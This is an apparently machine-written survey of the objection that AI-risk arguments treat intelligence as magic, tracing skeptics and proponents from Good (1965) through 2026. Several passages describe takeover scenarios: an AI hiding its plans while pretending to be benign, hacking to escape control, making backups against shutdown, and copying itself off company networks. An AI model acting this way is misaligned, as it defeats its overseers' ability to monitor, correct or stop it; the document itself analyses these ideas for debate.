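# The objection that superintelligence risk arguments treat intelligence as magic

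## The argument that the objection is aimed at

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring catastrophe on humanity starts from the claim that people dominate the Earth because of what their minds can do, and that machines could come to have better minds. Since 2008, skeptics have replied in various words that this argument treats intelligence as magic, an unlimited or unexplained power that can do whatever the scenario requires. In this report, "the magic objection" refers to this charge, "skeptics" to the people who make it, and "proponents" to the people who defend the risk argument.

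Both sides use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is a system that can do the broad range of intellectual tasks people can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the standard statement of the risk argument, defines superintelligence as a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition compares the system with people. It sets no upper limit on ability, but it doesn't require unlimited ability either.

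The core of the argument long predates Bostrom's work. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be utopia or human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The passage usually quoted comes from his later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that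 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

Good's argument was later criticized for treating intelligence as magic, but he described his aim as taking "more of the magic out of the brain" with a theory of how groups of neurons work together. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge (1993) quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequence, which Vinge took to be that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

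### The argument in steps

Stripped of its scenarios, the argument has four steps:

1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence.
2. Once they are good enough at AI research, they may improve themselves or build better successors, perhaps very quickly. This is the intelligence explosion.
3. Greater intelligence brings greater power over the world.
4. The machines' goals may conflict with ours.

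If all four hold, people could lose control of the future to machines that want something else.

To support the claim that machines can exceed us, Bostrom describes three forms a superintelligence might take. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the prospects of advanced AI, summarizes them in *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a guide for an online reading group on the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects and does best on work that can be divided into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things other animals can't. Any of the three could eventually produce the other two, so Bostrom says they all have the same "indirect reach".

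The supporting evidence is mostly about hardware. By Bostrom's figures, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Computers can also be larger than brains, and developers could copy and edit a digital mind. The speed and collective forms of superintelligence don't seem magical, because they need only human-style thinking, done faster or by more thinkers at once. The quality form is less clear, because nobody can describe in much detail the thoughts that people are unable to think.

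The claims about self-improvement are more ambitious. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) collects the standard statements. Bostrom's "fast takeoff" takes minutes, hours or days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the danger, wrote in 2008 that self-improvement past a critical point reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less".

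The step from intelligence to power gets its fullest treatment in Bostrom's sixth chapter. There he lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, and *Superintelligence 8* (2014), another of Grace's guides, gives the purpose of each:

| Superpower | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
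| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom uses "superpower" in a relative sense, despite the word's comic-book associations. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, which is a very high but finite bar. An AI would not need all six superpowers at the start, because one with strong research skills could build the others. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers make a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself and then becomes the main source of its own improvement. It prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and only then acts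 in the open.

The last step concerns goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. AI Frontiers (2025) summarizes its thesis as the claim that whoever builds superhuman AI loses control of it by default. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, they define intelligence as the work of predicting what will happen and steering toward an outcome. Good predictors converge because their predictions are checked against the same reality, but good steerers can pursue different outcomes, just as two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. Making a machine more capable therefore doesn't, by itself, make it pursue anything people want.

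### Cegłowski's six premises

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, one of the wittiest of the skeptics, took the trouble to lay out the argument before mocking it. He did so in a talk in Zagreb, which he posted on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). By his count Bostrom needs six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if extraordinarily complicated, configuration of matter.
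3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers still have plenty of room to get smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would run, and redesign itself, on the time scale of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski, a skeptic, reads the risk argument as allowing for limits. He writes under the third premise, "There's likely to be some natural limit on intelligence", but says we have no prior reason to think we are near it. He compares us to someone who has never seen a motorcycle and might think a cheetah is the fastest thing possible. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and he calls this an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer. He also grants, under the fourth premise, that computation has physical limits, though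 high ones.

Later in the same talk he compares the AI of these stories to a genie from folklore and describes it as "all-powerful". The six premises don't justify that word, because none of them is about power. Power comes up in the conclusion, where the machine models our emotions, persuades people to give it access to factories or the internet, and hacks into whatever it likes. Someone could accept all six premises and still ask why the persuasion and hacking would work.

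### Unlimited power, or power far beyond ours

Some of what proponents write reads like a claim of unlimited power, but they deny it when they address the question directly. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom holds that we don't know how smart a mind can be, only that synthetic minds can be much smarter than biological ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Very smart" in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of their supplement, and explain that machines "could get near those limits", meaning the limits of physical possibility.

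Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a small calculation. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose a machine needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. A billion operations a second then yield the equivalent of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They say the figure illustrates what physics permits and doesn't predict what simulating a real neuron would take. The calculation also doesn't show how much a mind could accomplish by thinking 10,000 times faster.

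Other defenders also concede that no amount of intelligence overrides physical law. The essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* opens with this concession, but objects that people apply the word "magic" to feats that some humans already manage.

Other statements and models are more open to the objection. A critic at the newsletter Understanding AI points to Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a superintelligence "hooked up to a webcam, would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis". The claim assumes that thought can get an enormous amount out of very little evidence. Although this breaks no law of physics, it is the sort of claim that leads skeptics to use the word "magic".

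Bostrom's mathematics is open to a similar complaint. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, works through one of Bostrom's growth models, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. This is hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, but here each doubling is quicker than the last, so that infinitely many fit into a finite time. No physical quantity grows like that for long. A well-known 1960 model of the human population followed the same kind of curve and reached infinity in 2026. Thorstad, a philosopher, is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but he doubts growth assumptions like these. The infinity is best read as a sign that the equation stops applying, but because the equation includes no limit on growth, it can't be used to work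 out where that happens.

Some of the looseness in the argument comes from its audience. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". A reader replying to a copy of the essay, under the heading *The Power of Intelligence*, objected that they had conflated two ideas. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed, would not be omniscient, but it would still be far more capable than us.

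The reply seems right, and the risk argument may need even less than that. Grace (2022) restates the case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to look for holes in it, and uses "superhuman" for systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She allows that disaster might come from exceptionally high intelligence, or from destructive ideas that minds only slightly beyond ours could reach. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough, and cite the Spanish conquistadors. The fair reading is that proponents claim power far beyond ours but within physical law. A skeptic can still answer that "within physical law" is a very loose bound, and that a machine limited only by physics could do nearly everything the genie does.

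### The step under attack

The magic objection is strongest against the step from "more intelligent than us" to "able to do almost anything". *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis makes this point. Bostrom says that a relatively small gain in brain size gave humans spectacular power. Davis replied that the much larger gains before humans appeared had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse.

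Luuk analyses the passage more formally. He distinguishes intelligence from knowledge, and both from control, which he defines as the actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Intelligence alone guarantees none of the three conditions for a fast catastrophe: a superintelligent system must already have the decisive knowledge or acquire it quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, and then misuse the control.

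*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason of the 2025 book, criticizes the book's definition of intelligence. The reviewer argues that if intelligence includes steering, then the definition already assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world. Google Maps predicts commute times but can't clear the traffic. The objection is half right. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition also covers Stockfish, a chess program that steers chess games better than any person and steers nothing else, so a system can be intelligent in their sense without being powerful in the world at large. But that means they need a separate argument that a system's steering would be broad and far-reaching.

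Skeptics attack the passage in three main ways. Some say that the claims can't be tested. It is hard to see what observation would contradict a promise that a smarter mind will find a way. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes how speculators reply to anyone who calls a feat impossible. They say that a chimp in a tree feels safe because it can't foresee arrows, ladders or helicopters. Others say that intelligence has no single scale. Ranking all minds by intelligence requires a quantity that a single number can express, and Cegłowski doubts that intelligence resembles processor speed in this way. The third objection is that proponents ignore limits, such as the unpredictability of chaotic systems or the time that experiments take.

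These arguments are separate and not fully consistent. A forecast that conflicts with a known physical limit can be tested, so a skeptic who shows the conflict can no longer call that forecast untestable.

None of the three concerns what goals the machine would have. A writer at Lawfare, reviewing the same book, separates the question of how hard alignment is (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) from the question of whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and treats both as open. The magic objection concerns the second question. Someone could accept it entirely and still expect machines to have goals hostile to ours but lack the means to win. Even if every version of the objection failed, a superintelligence with the aim Good wanted for it in 1959 would be enormously powerful but no danger to anyone.

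## How skeptics have worded the charge since 2008

Skeptics made the charge before they used the word "magic" for it. On 29 September 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, posted the short essay *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He wrote for people who were excited or worried about the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than us start making still smarter ones, causing runaway technical progress. Believers, of whom the inventor Ray Kurzweil was the best known, expected it by 2045.

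Kelly saw nothing to stop us from making a machine as smart as we are, and probably a smarter one. He bet that Google would produce it, perhaps well before 2045. But he disputed what is supposed to happen next. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had described an AI that takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few hours more, and two days later receives by FedEx the proteins for a self-assembling nanodevice. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after the AI arrived, because experiments take time. He stood by the essay and later reissued it unchanged on Substack.

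*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) is a review of Bostrom's book by a computer scientist at New York University. The journal Artificial Intelligence printed it in March 2015. Davis thought the first three chapters were the best survey of their material he had seen, but he rejected several assumptions, including that "large intelligence entails virtual omnipotence". He still called general AI "potentially dangerous" and had no objection to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence. One bibliographic entry for the review carries the heading *Scientific limitations to the non-scientific idea that super-intelligence will come*, which is more sweeping than anything Davis wrote.

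In this exchange, the proponent rather than the skeptic brought up magic. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, posted on 6 February 2015, replied that an AI "need not be magical or all-powerful" to have the kind of advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees. It also said that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims, for instance by attributing to him the view that intelligence is potentially infinite. That criticism is fair as applied to the main text of Davis's review, but Davis said in a footnote that he meant a quantity bounded only by the size of the universe and similar cosmological considerations.

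### The texts of 2016 to 2018

Cegłowski gave his talk on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for web developers. He said he hoped the audience would leave "a little dumber" and so more immune to the idea of superintelligence. The version posted on Idle Words has eleven arguments against the substance of Bostrom's case, with names like "The Argument From Emus", followed by ten about the people who believe it. He tells his audience "you believe in magic" when discussing the idea that we live in a computer simulation. When he discusses superintelligence itself, he generally compares it to a genie or God instead.

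Skeptics began using the word "magic" for the power of intelligence in 2017. That April, in an essay in the online magazine Backchannel, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI and countered each with a "heresy" of his own.

| Assumption Kelly attacks | His "heresy" |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
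| We will make AIs general-purpose, like ourselves | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the copying of human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

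The fifth heresy is thinkism again, and it repeats the 2008 passages on cancer and telomeres almost word for word. Kelly adds that the belief in thinking as "the magic super ingredient" is common among men who like to think. The first heresy is hard to reconcile with the 2008 essay, in which he expected a machine that was probably smarter than us. By 2017 he had decided that phrase was meaningless, but he doesn't mention the change. Near the end of the 2017 essay, he says he could be wrong about all five heresies and puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero".

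In September 2017, Brooks, who had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and founded the robot maker iRobot, published an essay on his own site about seven mistakes people make when they predict the future of AI (Brooks, 2017). The second is "Imagining Magic". He borrows the word from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who held that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks uses it for a technology so remote that nobody knows its limits, which makes claims about it impossible to refute. His complaint differs from Kelly's, who uses "magic" to mean a cure-all.

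A month later, MIT Technology Review ran a shortened version for a much wider audience. It keeps the passage on magic and the verdict that such reasoning is "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument". It omits an opening survey in which Brooks described belief in the Singularity and exclaimed "Techno religion!" The magazine's readers therefore saw his complaint about evidence without most of the mockery. It is unclear from the published text whether the survey was cut for tone or length.

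Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, made the charge in an essay published on 27 November 2017. He wrote that proponents of the intelligence explosion see intelligence as "a kind of superpower" that gives its holders "almost supernatural capabilities to shape their environment". His own list of essays gives the title as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, but nine days after it appeared, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) cited it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a much stronger claim. Chollet had been making part of the case since 2012, when he wrote that science advances at a steady pace despite exponentially growing resources. In the 2017 essay he also denied that general intelligence exists. His site now lists "general intelligence" among his main research interests,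 though he means a capacity for abstraction and not the ability to solve every possible problem.

MIRI answered that the sentence about superpowers was "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". It then gave "magic" a third meaning. An engineer in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner could not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because he wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature. In that sense, 2017 had magic by the standards of 1517, though nothing supernatural was involved. MIRI accepted that a superintelligence might look magical but denied that this counts against the idea.

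Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, brought the objection to its largest readership in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he accuses people worried about superintelligence of treating intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem and attain any goal. He points out that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, which a faster algorithm can't replace. In an interview with Quillette (2018), he called general AI "probably an incoherent concept", a "sloppy extrapolation of individual differences among human beings". But in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the collection *Possible Minds*, he treats AI as proof that knowledge and reason need no "miraculous powers of neural tissue", a point that proponents of the risk arguments also make when they argue that machines can think.

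The table sorts the texts of this first decade by the arguments they make.

| Text | Claims can't be tested | No single scale | Particular limits ignored | Intelligence need not bring power | Resembles religion or myth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, 2008 | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Davis, 2015 | – | Yes | – | Yes | In passing |
| Cegłowski, 2016 | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kelly, 2017 | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
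| Brooks, 2017 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Chollet, 2017 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Pinker, 2018 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

Only Brooks relies on the claim that the argument can't be tested. Doubts about a single scale of intelligence appear in five of the seven.

### From 2021 to 2026

In his March 2021 New Yorker article *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared Good's argument for an intelligence explosion to a medieval proof of the existence of God, a comparison discussed below.

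After that, the charge of untestability became more prominent, and people with a financial stake in AI began to make it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis the worriers had and what would falsify it, and said that their movement had become a cult. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book drew new replies. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work with AI, titled its reply *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Other replies included the computer scientist Cal Newport's *The Case Against Superintelligence*, published that autumn, and the review in Reason.

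Skeptics also continued to make the older complaint about omnipotence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a skeptical chapter on Kurzweil, describes his future as one in which "nearly all-powerful machines" satisfy every human desire at once. It also recalls his 2009 prediction that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, and remarks drily that this doesn't seem to have happened.

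The newest versions of the objection are narrower and more academic. Luuk's 2026 paper separates intelligence from knowledge and control. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from early 2026, criticizes the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. This is an academic version of Kelly's first heresy, but it has an implication many skeptics won't like. If intelligence has no single scale, a system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence, so a skeptic who accepts the paper can no longer treat a chatbot's silly mistakes as proof that it is unintelligent.

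### The comparison with religion

Several of these writers also say that the belief looks like a religion, a comparison that goes back to Kelly's first essay. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* describes the Singularity Summit of 2008, where its author debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful". Davis called Bostrom's hopes for a well-behaved superintelligence "messianic". He was sharper about the book's proposal to suggest to the AI that it may be living in a simulation whose makers will punish it for misbehaving. He saw this as the old belief in a God who punishes sin, open to the old objection that even if the Simulator exists, we have little reason to think He punishes anyone.

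Kelly makes the comparison at greatest length in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the copy of his 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He calls the superhuman AI a god and a Superman, and ends with the cargo cults of Micronesia. During the Second World War, aircraft dropped food and goods on isolated islands and then stopped coming. Islanders formed cults to pray for the planes' return, and Kelly says many were still waiting fifty years later. He suggests that people may one day look back on our time as the start of another such cult. The Long Now Foundation, which Kelly co-founded, used the headline "The AI Cargo Cult" when it directed readers to the essay.

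The cargo-cult comparison doesn't fit very well. The aircraft and cargo were real, but the islanders were wrong about what brought them. The parallel error in AI would be to think that some ritual will produce a superintelligence. Engineers who train larger models and measure the results are not making that error. The cults also prayed for the planes to return, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence.

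Kelly also uses "religious" as a label for his conclusion, not as evidence for it. He says that if the expectation rests on five assumptions with no evidence behind them, then it is more like a religious belief than a scientific one. His argument therefore depends on the five heresies, and the comparison to a cargo cult adds nothing to it. If one of the heresies fails, for example because machines turn out to be broadly better than people at intellectual tasks, the label no longer applies.

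Chiang's parallel is more exact because it compares two arguments. Anselm of Canterbury argued in the eleventh century that God is by definition the greatest being we can imagine, that a God who exists is greater than one who doesn't, and that God therefore exists. Critics of this "ontological argument" reply that nobody can define a thing into existence. Chiang sees the same reasoning in Good, who derives an intelligence explosion from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

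It follows from Good's definition that such a machine, if it existed, would be better than we are at designing machines, and Anselm's critics would accept that inference. But the definition can't show that anyone will build the machine, or that each generation would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Good separately predicted that the machine would be built, but his forecast failed. Chiang's parallel therefore applies to anyone who treats the definition as evidence for a real explosion, but not to a proponent who argues for the missing steps from hardware or from measured progress.

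### Cegłowski's outside arguments

Cegłowski saw more clearly than the other skeptics that an argument and the people making it can be assessed separately. Suppose, he says, that people in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years. On the inside view, you examine their reasons, and after an hour you may find that you can't answer them. On the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and you conclude that they are a cult, however good their reasons sound. In support, he cites an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used to read crackpot histories and find each one convincing. Since the histories contradicted one another, they couldn't all be true, and Alexander concluded that his sense of being persuaded was weak evidence.

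"Religion 2.0" is the best known of the ten outside arguments. Cegłowski says that believers in superintelligence imagine building something "functionally identical with God" instead of starting with God, which lets committed atheists have the comforts of faith. In his account, the AI is omnipotent, omniscient, and either benevolent or the Devil, and the belief comes with urgency and a need for money. He counts four ways the belief offers immortality: medical nanotechnology, brain scanning, reconstructing the dead from other people's memories, and backups kept by whoever runs the simulation we live in.

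Part of this resemblance comes from Cegłowski's own retelling of the risk argument. None of its four steps requires omnipotence or refers to immortality, resurrection or the galaxy. He says that anyone persuaded by AI risk has to adopt "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs". Many proponents do hold some of them, but a person can fear a machine that outmanoeuvres governments without believing in immortality.

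Most of Cegłowski's other outside arguments concern what the belief does to people. He says it lets them multiply tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of future lives until no other cause seems worth working on. He recalls that people under communism were also told to fix the world first and wait for happiness to trickle down. He also argues that the belief leads rich men to think they are Batman and gives companies an excuse to collect more data, because AI depends on data. In his account, believers start to behave like the AI they fear, using Bostrom's six superpowers as a checklist. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI. These are serious complaints, and some have aged well, but they concern the belief's consequences and don't show that it is false.

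Two of the ten do bear on whether the belief is true. Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for programmers", meaning it is fun to think about but can't be tested by experiment. This belongs with the inside arguments, in the other half of the talk. He also says that enthusiasts gain credibility with one another by having outlandish ideas. If he is right, strange conclusions will accumulate in the group whether or not they are correct, and agreement among its members is weaker evidence than it looks.

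True claims can also look mad from the outside, which makes it risky to rely on the outside view. Cegłowski's talk opens with an example from 1945, when somebody asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. From the outside, that question sounds like something the talk's robed visitors would ask, but physicists at Los Alamos settled it from the inside by calculating that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Cegłowski would reply that the physicists understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody understands minds. That lack of understanding is a good reason for both sides to have low confidence.

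In his second example, a great alchemist reads a modern chemistry textbook and learns that we really can turn base metals into gold, and that stars do such things all the time. He says this would sound like "pure mysticism" to the alchemist. If true chemistry would have sounded mystical to an alchemist like Newton, a claim about minds can also sound mystical and be true. AI risk resembles a doomsday cult in some ways and a technical warning from scientists in others. To decide which resemblance matters, one has to look at the reasons for concern, which means returning to the inside view.

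The outside view can still help people decide how much to trust the believers. Most people can't check an argument about recursive self-improvement, so they have to rely on someone else's judgement. They have reason to discount the confidence of people who hope for immortality, or whose friends admire them for being alarming. Forecasters' track records are better evidence than how they dress, and the dates Kurzweil gave for his own rejuvenation and Good gave for his machine both count against forecasters of this kind. They count less against Bostrom because, as Davis complained, he doesn't say when he expects any of it to happen.

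The same discount has to apply to the skeptics. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Mechanize's business depends on AI that can do more and more of people's work. Kelly concluded in 2008 that "you can relax", which is pleasant to hear. None of this refutes them, just as the promise of eternal life doesn't refute Kurzweil.

Some skeptics avoid the comparison. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Singularity Is Far* that we know too little about the Singularity to say much of value about it. He considers the possibility remote, but finds "nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives" to it. Even Kelly, who called the superhuman AI a god, agrees with those who worry about it that we should work on giving AIs values that match ours. He compares the risk to an asteroid strike, which is unlikely but worth some preparation, so he seems to treat it as more than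 a myth.

Skeptics also have a practical reason to leave religion out, because proponents answer substantive criticism. MIRI described Davis's review as one of the more substantive critiques it had seen. It responded to Chollet's essay point by point because, it said, the essay was "mostly on-point and kept to the object-level arguments". A proponent who is told he belongs to a cult can take offence and ignore the question of telomeres and particle colliders.

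## The charge that the claims cannot be tested

If the comparison with religion depends on the state of the evidence, the skeptic has to say what is wrong with the evidence. Brooks tries to do this in "Imagining Magic". He starts from the remark that gave him the word "magic", which is known as Clarke's third law. (Clarke's first law says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and Brooks admits that he should probably be wary of that one.)

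To explain the third law, Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late seventeenth century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. Newton watches a film of the English countryside, listens to church music, and learns to zoom in on the pages of his own annotated *Principia*. Brooks doubts that Newton could give even a rough account of how the phone works. Newton would also guess badly about what else it could do. He might expect it to work forever, as a prism does, because he knows nothing about electricity or recharging. The phone gives light without fire, so he might wonder if it can turn lead into gold. But he might never think of using it to talk to someone on the other side of the world.

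The argument goes like this:

1. To people who don't understand it, a sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.
2. People don't know the limits of something that is magic to them.
3. If they don't know its limits, they can't rule out any claim about what it can do.
4. A claim that nothing could rule out is not falsifiable, which means that no possible observation would contradict it.
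5. AGI and superintelligence are this far beyond what we understand.
6. So nobody can refute claims about their power, and belief in those claims is a matter of faith.

Brooks's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that if we don't know a technology's limits, we can't rule out anything it might do. That assumption is mistaken. Newton couldn't have explained the phone, but he could have ruled out quite a lot about it. For example, he could have been sure from his own mechanics that it couldn't throw a cannonball without recoiling. Brooks himself rules something out when he adds that nothing in the universe is without limit.

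Newton's bad guesses are testable too. If he leaves the phone on for a couple of days, he will find out that it doesn't work forever, and if he puts it next to some lead, he will find out that it doesn't make gold. He can run these tests because he has the phone, but nobody has a superintelligence to examine. So the example supports only the conclusion that people can't yet check many claims about superintelligence, which is narrower than the conclusion Brooks draws.

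### Three different complaints

When skeptics call the risk argument unfalsifiable, they may mean that it is compatible with every possible observation. Suppose somebody says that all advanced AIs are hostile, and that those that behave badly are showing their hostility while those that behave well are hiding it. As it stands, this claim predicts nothing about how an AI will behave, so no amount of waiting or measuring could test it.

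Critics may instead mean that nobody can test the argument yet. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revives Cegłowski's comparison with string theory. The usual complaint about string theory is that its distinctive effects would show up only at energies no accelerator can reach. That makes the theory very hard to test, but not empty. Likewise, the claim that a machine better than every human at every intellectual task would overthrow its host government within a year rules out many outcomes, even though nobody can check it until the machine exists.

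The remaining complaint is about how people defend the argument. A proponent may start with a definite claim and then meet every obstacle by saying that the machine would be smarter than that. Brooks had often run into this when he debated whether to fear AGI. People told him that he didn't understand how powerful it would be, and he replied, "That is not an argument."

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this kind of defence. It examines the argument that humanity would pass several checkpoints at which it could still stop a dangerous machine. Pinker's version is that if a Doomsday Computer worries you, "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors pointed out that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips until the whole economy was automated, so it would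 have reason to keep us alive. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

Swoboda and colleagues reject all the checkpoints that come after the machine exists, because they think the case for them underestimates what a superintelligence could do. They quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, note that it covers planning and persuasion, and infer that the machine is "likely to find ways to acquire resources without human assistance". They argue that it will hack its way to weapons if people deny it access, and that it will have anticipated any attempt to switch it off and made backups.

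The definition of superintelligence implies that the machine would plan and persuade better than we do. But we can't infer from it how far those skills would get a machine running on a computer with no network connection, or one that needed chips from a factory that couldn't run without its human workers. The same appeal to the definition can be made against any proposed safeguard, so it can't help an engineer decide which ones are worth having.

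The paper's argument is stronger on the checkpoint before the machine exists, where it uses ordinary evidence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in AI development, and none of the leading laboratories joined. If several had stopped, that would have counted against the paper's pessimism about cooperation.

"It would be smarter than that" can also be a good answer. If a friend has a clever plan for beating the chess engine Stockfish, you can tell him it will fail even if you don't know which move will refute it. Your prediction rests on a long record of games, and if your friend still doubts you, he can play one. A superintelligence has no such record yet, in politics or in anything else.

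### How to make such a claim testable

A claim about a future machine becomes testable when it specifies an ability, the resources the machine may use, and a deadline. Testers need to know which ability to look for, and fixing the resources and the deadline keeps the claim's defenders from explaining away a failure by saying that the machine needed a bigger computer or more time. If a machine stays confined, someone who claims that no confinement could hold a superintelligence can always say that this machine wasn't intelligent enough. By contrast, a company could run a realistic trial of the claim that a particular AI, with an ordinary employee's network access and a fixed amount of computing power, will copy itself to a computer outside the company within thirty days without the security staff noticing.

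*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, illustrates how defining terms makes a forecast easier to test. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. The verdict was "Mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities made the forecast hard to evaluate. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he could, and the verdict was simply "False".

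Specific predictions are more likely to be wrong than vague ones. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write the AI 2027 scenario discussed below, acknowledges this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, but says it is still valuable to work things out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even when each one is unlikely. Proponents who want to persuade skeptics therefore have to accept that they may look foolish if a dated prediction fails.

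### Andreessen and Mechanize

In his 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen asked for a testable hypothesis and also asked, "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" The main answer he reported was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He was right to find this unsatisfying, since one can say it of any disaster. His question about the danger zone is more useful, because answering it means identifying warning signs that someone could measure before anything terrible happened.

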